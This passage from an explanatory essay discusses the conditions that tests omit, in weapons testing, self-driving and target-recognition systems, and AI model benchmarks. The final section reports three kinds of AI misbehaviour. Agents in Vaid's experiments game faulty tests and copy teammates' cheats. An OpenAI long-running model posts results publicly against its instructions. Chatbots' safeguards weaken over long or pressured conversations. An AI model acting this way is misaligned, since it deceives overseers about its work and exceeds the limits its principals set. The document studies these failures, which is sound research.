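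DOT&E then analysed the Navy's combat data. The missiles had generally performed well, but nearly all the data came from daytime attacks at one altitude on stationary targets. Even with only two levels each, time of day, altitude and target motion give eight combinations, and the combat data covered only one of them well. The Navy agreed to work with DOT&E on a new test design to fill the gaps.

The Navy had a point, because testers find it hard to reproduce real enemies and ordinary crews under pressure. For daytime attacks on stationary targets, the combat record may have been better evidence than any test range could provide. But nobody had designed that record to cover the range of uses, and it came from the kit before the update. Crews in combat also choose when to fire. If they avoided night attacks because they doubted the equipment, that choice would partly explain their high success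 rate. DOT&E doesn't say whether this happened.

The question came up again in June 2025, when American bombers dropped 14 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, 30,000-pound bombs for destroying bunkers, on Iranian nuclear sites. DOT&E's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP) Modification* repeats a statement by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that all 14 guided accurately and "functioned as intended". In July DOT&E stopped overseeing the programme to upgrade the bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that it did so because of the bomb's success. DOT&E gives no reason, and it was reviewing its whole oversight list that year.

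If 14 attempts were independent and all succeeded, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 19 percent. The 14 bomb drops in the Iran strike were not very varied. According to The War Zone's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator’s Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future*, 12 of the bombs fell on one site, six into each of two holes, and two fell on another site. A month after the strike, the agency that helped create the bomb was still waiting for a full assessment of the damage. Even a bomb that works as intended can miss the important part of a bunker if the intelligence about the layout is wrong.

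The upgrade addresses that problem with a smart fuze, meant to make the bomb more effective when planners know less about the target. DOT&E still wants the Air Force to fund the tests needed before the fuze's "eventual fielding", so the June strike presumably provided no evidence about the fuze. The programme had missed its planned tests in fiscal years 2021 and 2022, and had cut its small-scale tests of the bomb's destructive effect by about half.

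### Twelve missiles or six

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is launched from aircraft and uses its own sensors to find a ship. The Navy had agreed to fire 12 in flight tests for an early assessment, then asked to fire only six because of its budget. According to DOT&E, the smaller plan left out variations in distance to the target and angle of approach, both of which could affect whether the missile hits.

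Neither plan could prove much on a simple count of hits and misses. Twelve hits out of 12 would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 percent, and six out of six with a rate of up to 39 percent. The Navy could have kept more of the distances and angles by firing fewer missiles at each, giving up repeat shots instead of whole conditions.

DOT&E had a second objection. The Navy planned to use a simulation for most of the assessment, and it needed the live shots to check the simulation. An invented example shows why the number matters. Suppose the simulation predicts hits 90 percent of the time, but the real missile hits only 60 percent of the time. The testers decide to reject the simulation if they get 8 hits or fewer out of 12, or 3 or fewer out of 6. Either rule would reject a correct simulation less than 3 percent of the time. With 12 shots, they would catch the faulty simulation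 77 percent of the time, and with six, only 46 percent. (Measuring how far each missile lands from its aim point would help in both cases.)

DOT&E called 12 missiles "minimally adequate" and refused to approve fewer, and the Navy accepted the decision. Still, DOT&E's 2020 entry on the missile, *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, found that the early assessment had limited realism and several hardware and software failures. Limits on the live tests had also kept the Navy from completing the simulation's accreditation, its formal approval for this use. DOT&E recommended testing the next version, LRASM 1.1, in all expected conditions.

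The Navy fielded that version in November 2023, before its dedicated operational test began. In the 2024 entry, DOT&E reported that the missile could hit its target in the "benign conditions" of the tests up to then. In March 2025 the Navy fired seven of the missiles at a moving target at sea. DOT&E describes this test as more realistic and more stressing than earlier ones, but the results are classified. As of the 2025 annual report, the Navy still relied mostly on a simulation to cover the harder conditions. It had not accredited that simulation, and DOT&E wanted more realistic live tests so that the Navy could check the simulation properly.

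### When results carry over to untested conditions

Testers have good grounds to predict performance in a condition they haven't tried if they understand the mechanism and have checked a model of it against reality. For example, the Patriot's clock error grew steadily, so eight hours of data were enough to predict when a battery would lose its targets.

Most systems are harder to model, but the principle can still work. For the F-35's operational test, crews flew the final 42 percent of the required mission trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, the Pentagon's shared simulator, after a thorough check of the simulator, according to DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report*. But DOT&E decided that the simulation for LTAMDS, the Army's new air defence radar, was not validly accredited for an early operational test, so it drew no conclusion about the radar's effectiveness against tactical ballistic missiles.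 It did report on aircraft and other air-breathing threats, for which it had enough data.

Without a model, testers may be able to rely on a trend if it is smooth and they have tested it. Suppose the drone can fly for 30 minutes at 20 °C, 27 minutes at 10 °C and 24 minutes at 0 °C. A straight line through these points predicts 22.5 minutes at −5 °C, which is probably about right. It also predicts 18 minutes at −20 °C, which is much less certain because the battery may stop working before it gets that cold. The makers can check the line by flying at −10 °C, where it predicts 21 minutes. If the prediction is right, they have some reason to trust the line a little further, which three more flights at 10 °C would not give them.

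A gradual change in one part can make the whole system fail suddenly. Tests of a Type 45 turbine alone would have shown it losing power gradually in hot air, but not at what point the ship would black out. Ariane's horizontal bias had a similar threshold at 32,767. Testers therefore need to look for limits, switches and changes of operating mode between the tested conditions and the new one before extending a trend.

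When testing a ship's close-range missile defences with a crew aboard, testers have to fire the target so that it crosses well to one side of the ship, and turn it away while it is still far off. The Navy argued in 2014 that it could test its next destroyer's defences without an unmanned ship carrying the same combat system. DOT&E replied that results from these easier shots "cannot be extrapolated" to realistic attacks. The ship DOT&E wanted was expensive, but its reasoning holds up, because a target that turns away early provides no data on the last seconds of an attack, when the defences have the least time to react.

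## Driving and target-recognition systems in darkness, bad weather and unfamiliar scenes

Engineers can often calculate how a battery or gas turbine will perform slightly outside the conditions they tested. This is much harder for software that has learned to recognise objects from example images. Nobody can write down the rule it uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, so its daytime results are a poor basis for predicting how it will perform at night. Developers of automated vehicles address this partly by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions for which they designed the system.

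### The operational design domain

According to J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, a driving system's operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to operate in) can cover geography, weather, time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. The developer writes the domain, and in some places a regulator approves it. In September 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles let Cruise deploy self-driving cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, in weather no worse than light rain and light fog. Waymo's permit, issued at the same time, allowed driving at up to 65 mph and in rain and light fog.

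Software can't check for a condition like "light fog" until someone defines it with a number, such as visibility in metres. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) also proposes recording how often each condition occurs, so that test cases can match real use.

A car can easily check its position against a map and the time against a clock. Weather is harder, because fog interferes with the same cameras that the system would use to notice it. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent Tesla a list of questions that shows how many steps are involved. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how much time passes between events such as these:

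- Something that obscures the road comes into view.
- The system recognises that its vision may be degraded.
- It decides whether to carry on or disengage.
- It alerts the driver.
- It disengages, perhaps after braking or steering.

A car travelling at speed *v* needs about *vt* + *v*²/2*a* metres to stop, where *t* is the reaction time and *a* is the braking rate. At 60 mph (26.8 metres per second), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 92 metres. If fog prevents the cameras from recognising a stopped car until it is 60 metres away, a car approaching it should be travelling at no more than about 45 mph, or 33 mph if an inattentive driver needs three seconds to react. The system therefore has to respond to the fog itself, because it will often be too late if it waits until it detects something in the fog.

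In a car with driver assistance, the system hands control back to the driver, who is supposed to be watching the road. A driverless car has to reach a safe state by itself, usually by pulling over or stopping, and this fallback can also fail in some conditions. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

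### Confining the car or confining the claim

California requires the maker of a driverless car to certify that the car cannot drive itself outside its declared domain. With driver assistance, the manual describes where the system works, but the driver can often switch it on elsewhere.

In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The owner's manual recommended Autopilot for highways with limited access, which have no crossing traffic, but the car did not enforce this. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, asked carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they had designed them for. In March 2019 a Tesla driver died in a very similar crash at Delray Beach, Florida. According to the NTSB, Tesla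 held that limits on operating conditions don't apply to driver-assistance systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

Tesla's argument has some merit. Ordinary cruise control also works on any road, and nobody expects it to be restricted to certain ones. But drivers can decide well only if they know the system's limits and stay alert, and people tend to pay less attention when a car handles routine driving smoothly. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep while the car drove itself. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was on.

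*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automated car's safety record comes from a particular mix of places, weather, roads and traffic, and that any wider conclusion needs more evidence. If a company compares its crash rate on dry motorways with the rate for all drivers on all roads, much of the difference may come from the roads.

### A pedestrian away from a crossing: Tempe

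On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. Despite the darkness, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 43 mph. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected her soon afterwards. Hard braking from that speed would have stopped the car in under 30 metres.

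The NTSB's 2019 report on the collision found that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Herzberg was not at a crossing, so the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

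The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency action. That left 0.2 seconds, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for times when Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter, and its emergency braking system avoided the collision in 17.

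The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks. The operator was the safeguard for everything the software couldn't handle, but that doesn't excuse leaving out people who cross between junctions. People do this every day, and the median at that spot had paved paths, along with signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing there. In terms of K, S ⊢ R, the engineers had built a traffic rule into K as if it described how people behave.

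Uber learned of the gap from Herzberg's death. It then changed the software to allow for people crossing the road anywhere, removed the one-second delay, and left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

### Automatic braking for pedestrians after dark

Most ordinary cars have no lidar. Their automatic emergency braking relies on cameras, often together with radar, and cameras can work poorly in darkness. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, began rating pedestrian braking in 2019, it tested only in daylight. Its testers drove toward dummies that were crossing the road or walking along the edge.

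In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the institute published a study of nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes, comparing cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years with and without pedestrian braking. The system cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall, but the effect varied with lighting conditions.

| Light | Odds of a pedestrian crash with the system |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
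| Dawn, dusk or night, with street lighting | 33% lower |
| Dark, without street lighting | no difference |

People who buy cars with more safety equipment may also drive more carefully. That could explain part of the benefit, but it would hardly explain why the benefit disappeared on unlit roads. Cicchino also found no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

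The overall figure is an average, like the one in the drone example. If the system prevents about a third of crashes in the light and none on dark, unlit roads, an overall reduction of 27 percent means that only about one crash in six happened on such roads. But roughly three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the US happen in the dark, so a system can have a good average and still fail to prevent many fatal crashes.

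The institute added a night test in 2022. Only four of the first 23 vehicles earned its highest rating, and 12 earned the lowest rating or no credit. From 2023 it required good results at night for its top safety award, which gave carmakers a commercial reason to improve. The night test still covered a limited set of conditions. In January 2025 the institute reported that two of three cars it tested often failed to slow down for a dummy in clothing with reflective strips, of the kind roadworkers wear to be seen at night.

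In 2024 NHTSA issued a standard, FMVSS 127, that would require automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. The standard covers pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight, and NHTSA projected that it would save at least 360 lives a year. David Harkey, the IIHS president, told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had specifically asked for the darkness requirement after its research showed how poorly existing systems performed at night. He was disappointed that carmakers got so long to comply.

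Carmakers may now get more time to meet FMVSS 127, the automatic emergency braking standard. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that a lawsuit and a regulatory freeze had already left them unsure when the standard would take effect and in what form. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, treats the extension as settled, but the public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal is published. The announcement says that preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems with avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* quotes the agency's concern that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which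 could not then be sold.

The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay" in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the group also found it odd that the government was speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which use automatic braking too. The comparison is imperfect because many driverless cars carry expensive sensors that family cars lack.

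If most systems fail under a hard condition, postponing the deadline is better than deleting the condition. Everyone can still see that the cars don't meet the standard, and engineers still have a target. But for two more years, buyers will be choosing among cars that don't have to pass a federal test in the dark. The government's consumer ratings would have helped them compare cars, but NHTSA (2025) postponed its plan to add pedestrian braking to the ratings by one model year. The agency may also change or drop the requirement itself, because it is asking for comments on whether it is practicable and on the risk of cars braking for no reason.

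### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads while the driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By the end of the first phase in March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency also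 revealed further crashes in which FSD had, in each case, lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't necessarily mean it would have prevented them.

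NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents that may be related. As Transport Topics notes, this step could provide the basis for seeking a recall. The agency's July letter contains 24 requests, several of which ask directly about missing conditions:

- which kinds of reduced visibility the system can recognise, which make it hand over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise at all;
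- how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
- how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train and test the detection software;
- why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The letter also lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", replying to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe such statements will think the system can drive in any conditions. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

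It isn't yet clear which of Tesla's documents, if any, left out glare and fog. The company evidently knew about them, since it built software to detect them, and one of the internal documents NHTSA wants to know more about is titled "Radar Saves Us". The weakness could lie in the training examples, the alert threshold or the limits of the cameras. A sensitive threshold would produce many false alarms, which annoy drivers and can make a car brake unnecessarily. NHTSA has asked what Tesla gave up to reduce false alarms. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they added their one-second delay.

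Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not show that FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, because that comparison requires knowing how many miles FSD drives in fog. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla said that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. The investigation is also limited by the letter's definition of reduced visibility, which leaves out darkness and general rain on the grounds that headlights and wipers can clear them.

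Outsiders can't always check whether a crash happened in the conditions the driving system was designed for. Carmakers have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, and their reports include this information. But according to OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026), Tesla withheld it, the software version and the description of what happened from the public versions of its reports on three fatal crashes between October 2025 and May 2026. Tesla had verified that driver assistance was on shortly before all three crashes.

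Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the ones on alerts, false alarms and "Radar Saves Us". The investigation was still open in early December, and NHTSA had not announced a recall.

### A limit that the car enforces

Passengers can't send Waymo's driverless taxis outside the area that the company has mapped and approved, and the company can pause the service in bad weather. Early one morning in April 2023, five of the cars drove into thick fog in San Francisco, although their permit covered only light fog. They stopped on a residential street and blocked traffic. Waymo said it would update the software to handle fog better.

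The stopped Waymo cars probably frustrated the drivers behind them, but blocking a street is far better than driving on at full speed with poor vision. Waymo also learned from the stop which condition its cars couldn't yet handle, without anyone being hurt.

Waymo's crash record suggests that the approach works. Lin and colleagues discuss a study, led by Waymo researchers, of 7.14 million miles with no human driver. It found about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmarks for human drivers. A later Waymo study of 56.7 million miles found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Only Waymo has data detailed enough for this work, so independent researchers should repeat it where they can. The studies also can't separate how well the software drives from the effect of the limits. Passengers benefit from both, but the results don't carry over to a city with heavy snow.

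Even an enforced operating domain can omit a condition. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and sometimes to ask a remote employee for confirmation. It had not planned for thousands of dark junctions at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out the traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in a day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Waymo said afterwards that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

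### Target recognition from the air

Military target-recognition software searches images from drones, aircraft and satellites for targets such as tanks and missile launchers. It has the same difficulties as a car's cameras, and enemies add to these difficulties by hiding or disguising the targets.

Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in images from a sensor looking down at a slant (Patrick Tucker, *Defense One*, December 2021). When the Air Force gave it images from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but its own confidence was 90 percent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

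The false confidence is more worrying than the low accuracy. An analyst who trusts the program's confidence figure will expect about ten mistakes in 100 identifications, but there will be 75. A program usually learns to estimate its confidence from the same kind of images that it learns to recognise, so both the estimate and the recognition can fail in unfamiliar conditions. A confidence score is therefore a poor way to detect that a system is operating outside its domain, unless testers have checked the score on images from outside that domain.

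In this case the training data lacked the steep viewing angle, which the Air Force discovered with little effort by trying the program on a second sensor. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account can't show how much each change contributed.

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for finding objects in military imagery, began in 2017 with video from drones over the Middle East. In February 2024 Katrina Manson of *Bloomberg* reported that, in use by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for soldiers, and that its figure could fall below 30 percent in snow. Snow can cover a vehicle's outline and change its contrast with the ground, and footage of Middle Eastern deserts would contain very little snow.

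An army can still benefit from software that is less accurate than its soldiers, because the software searches far more images than they could and a person checks what it finds. That check catches false detections but not missed tanks, since nobody may ever look at the images they are in. If commanders know that Maven misses most tanks in snow, and not just that its overall figure is 60 percent, they can assign more analysts on snowy days.

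Both accounts reached the public through journalists, and neither came with a test report that outsiders could examine. Few more recent figures broken down by weather or viewing angle are public. Armed forces have good reason to keep such figures secret, because an enemy who knew that snow hides tanks from the software would move its tanks when it snows. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024, so Maven may now do much better in snow, but higher average accuracy would not be evidence of that.

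## Conditions missing from tests of language models and AI agents

Anyone can look up hundreds of test results for the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whereas few outsiders know how well Maven works in snow. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies, computer code and other text. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, to work through a task in many steps. Researchers usually test both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An evaluation specification serves as the test plan and sets the tasks, the instructions and tools provided with them, and the scoring.

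A language model's operating conditions include how long a conversation lasts, how clearly the user describes the task, which language the user writes in, and what other software or agents are involved. Most benchmarks keep these conditions easy, so a model can do better in tests than in use. Researchers call this difference the evaluation gap.

### Why tests favour short, clear tasks

Most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Real jobs are often messier because one task depends on another, other people are involved, and the goal may change along the way.

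Cost is one reason to prefer simple tests. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, explains in its *Research Update* (2025) that automatic checks are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations for *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* at a cost of about $5,000, or roughly 2.5 cents each. They acknowledge that conversations with real users would have been more natural. Hiring people for that many conversations would have cost far more.

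Researchers also want to repeat a test and compare models. If every model gets the same question, a difference in their scores comes from the models or from chance. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so after a few exchanges two models may be answering different questions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives fairness as a reason for using self-contained tasks, since neither the AI nor the people it is compared with can use earlier knowledge of a project. The times people take on these tasks therefore resemble those of a new hire, and someone who already knows the project may be much faster.

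Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each attempt and rewards the successful ones. METR (2026) pointed out in January that anything a program can grade can also be used for training. Models therefore get intensive practice at the kind of task found in automatically scored benchmarks, and they may improve at it faster than at other work.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

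Laban and colleagues studied what happens when users don't explain everything at once. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. In one math problem, a boy called Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the other facts in separate messages. If the melting comes last, a model that answers early will say three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

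Another language model played the user. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, and ran each instruction ten times in three formats. Besides the original instruction and the separate messages, they tried sending all the pieces as a list in one message, to check whether the new wording alone caused problems. These are the average scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces in separate messages |
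|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

Across all the models and tasks, scores averaged 95 percent of the original with the list but only 61 percent with separate messages. The wording explains little of that 39 percent drop.

The models mostly became less consistent. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16 percent on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, offer a complete answer too soon, and then build on it after new facts had made it wrong. The researchers also varied the number of pieces for two models and found that two messages were enough to cause the problem.

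Reminders helped only partly. When the user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average rose from 59 to 77, compared with 93 for the original instruction. The earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation. Someone whose chat has gone wrong would probably do better to start a new one with all the facts in the first message.

These conversations were artificial. Few people reveal exactly one fact per message, and a real user might point out a mistake. But the simulated user always supplied every fact eventually and rarely strayed from the subject, and a model got credit if any of its attempts was right. Laban and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimated the loss in real use. That seems likely for users who are vague about what they want, but less likely for users who read each answer carefully and correct any mistakes.

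### Safeguards in long conversations

Conversation length can also affect safety. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and can weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. A test that scores only the first reply would not detect this failure.

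NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a milder example. Reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all five declined. A benchmark of only opening questions would have recorded just those refusals. The reporters then said they were in a hurry, and within two or three messages four of the chatbots had listed candidates to match the voter's views.

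The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI has since tested an updated GPT-5 in longer, more challenging conversations and found it over 95 percent reliable. How reassuring this is depends on whether the figure counts replies or whole conversations. If 95 percent of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 difficult replies has only a 36 percent chance of containing no failure (0.95²⁰). The result is much better if 95 percent of whole conversations are acceptable. In either case, OpenAI was testing its own product on conversations chosen to be hard. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates in May for cases where signs of risk build up gradually.

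Agents can also work for hours without a user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to run for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it published a result on a public website, despite instructions to post results only on an internal channel. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour. The company noticed it because the trial was limited and monitored, and then paused access to the model.

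Like the Patriot's clock error, this fault depended on running time. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained the new model to remember them better. It also built tests from the incidents, added a monitor that follows the whole session, and replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Tests built from past incidents are realistic, but they can't include kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

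### Vague tasks without a clean check

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the measure, rated most of the tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 awkward features each one had. Real work often has these features, such as the lack of a clear definition of success.

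The average task had 3.2 of the 16 awkward features. Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict, but improved over time at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that progress on benchmarks isn't limited to the cleaner ones. No task had more than eight of the features, so the results don't show how agents would do on a task with 12.

METR has also compared automatic checks with human judgement. In its August 2025 study, an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38 percent of the time. Researchers read 15 of its attempts, including four that had passed, and found none that the projects could have used without further work. The four that had passed needed about 26 minutes of repairs on average, often because the agent had written too few tests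 or poor documentation.

Four is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing attempts were usable, there would be about a 6 percent chance of finding none in four. METR (2026) followed up in March with a much larger study, in which four maintainers of well-known software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. METR measured that strictness by having them review human-written changes that the projects had accepted, of which they approved only 68 percent.

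The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. A programmer could probably fix some of the faults by telling the agent to follow the project's style. But someone who takes a benchmark score of 60 percent to mean that an agent solves 60 percent of real problems will expect too much.

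Companies have begun to publish results from their own work, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares them with benchmark-based forecasts. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast. If experts are ten times as fast, a gap of three or four times remains. The exact multiples deserve little weight, because Naam's figures also include an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and the forecasts extend METR's chart beyond the models it measured.

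UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a new benchmark that tests agents on everyday office work with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. Its designers drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with real agents. The leading agents failed over a third of their attempts. In one task, they overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5 percent of the time. Of the attempts that got the right result, about 10 percent broke at least one safety requirement, which a check of the result alone would have missed.

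### Other agents

METR's original tasks never involved other agents, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists this among their unrealistic features. Companies increasingly let agents work in teams, where each can read what the others have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads in such teams.

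Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, while a dishonest one could write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

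Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The 94 percent seems to come from teams in which the cheats arose on their own, and some of those problems may simply have been easier to cheat on. In other experiments, Vaid planted cheats in the record and changed only their number, which is stronger evidence that seeing them made the difference:

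| OpenAI model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

gpt-4.1 looks more honest than gpt-5.6-terra when no cheat is in view, but much less honest when one cheat is. A buyer who compared them only without a cheat in view could therefore pick the wrong model for a team. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

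Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. They had learned a method that worked on the faulty test, even if they also knew the reviewer disapproved. Warnings from honest teammates helped more. In one experiment without labels on the code, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheat. With one warning in the team chat, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, two did.

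Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheater in each. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and other agents 2 percent. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

All the tasks were programming problems whose tests no agent could pass honestly, and most of the experiments used a single model and a planted cheat. In ordinary work most tests are correct, so agents have less reason to cheat and should do so less often. How often a first cheat appears in real teams is still unknown. The experiments do show that a model's behaviour when it works alone is a poor guide to its behaviour among other agents.

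### Languages other than English

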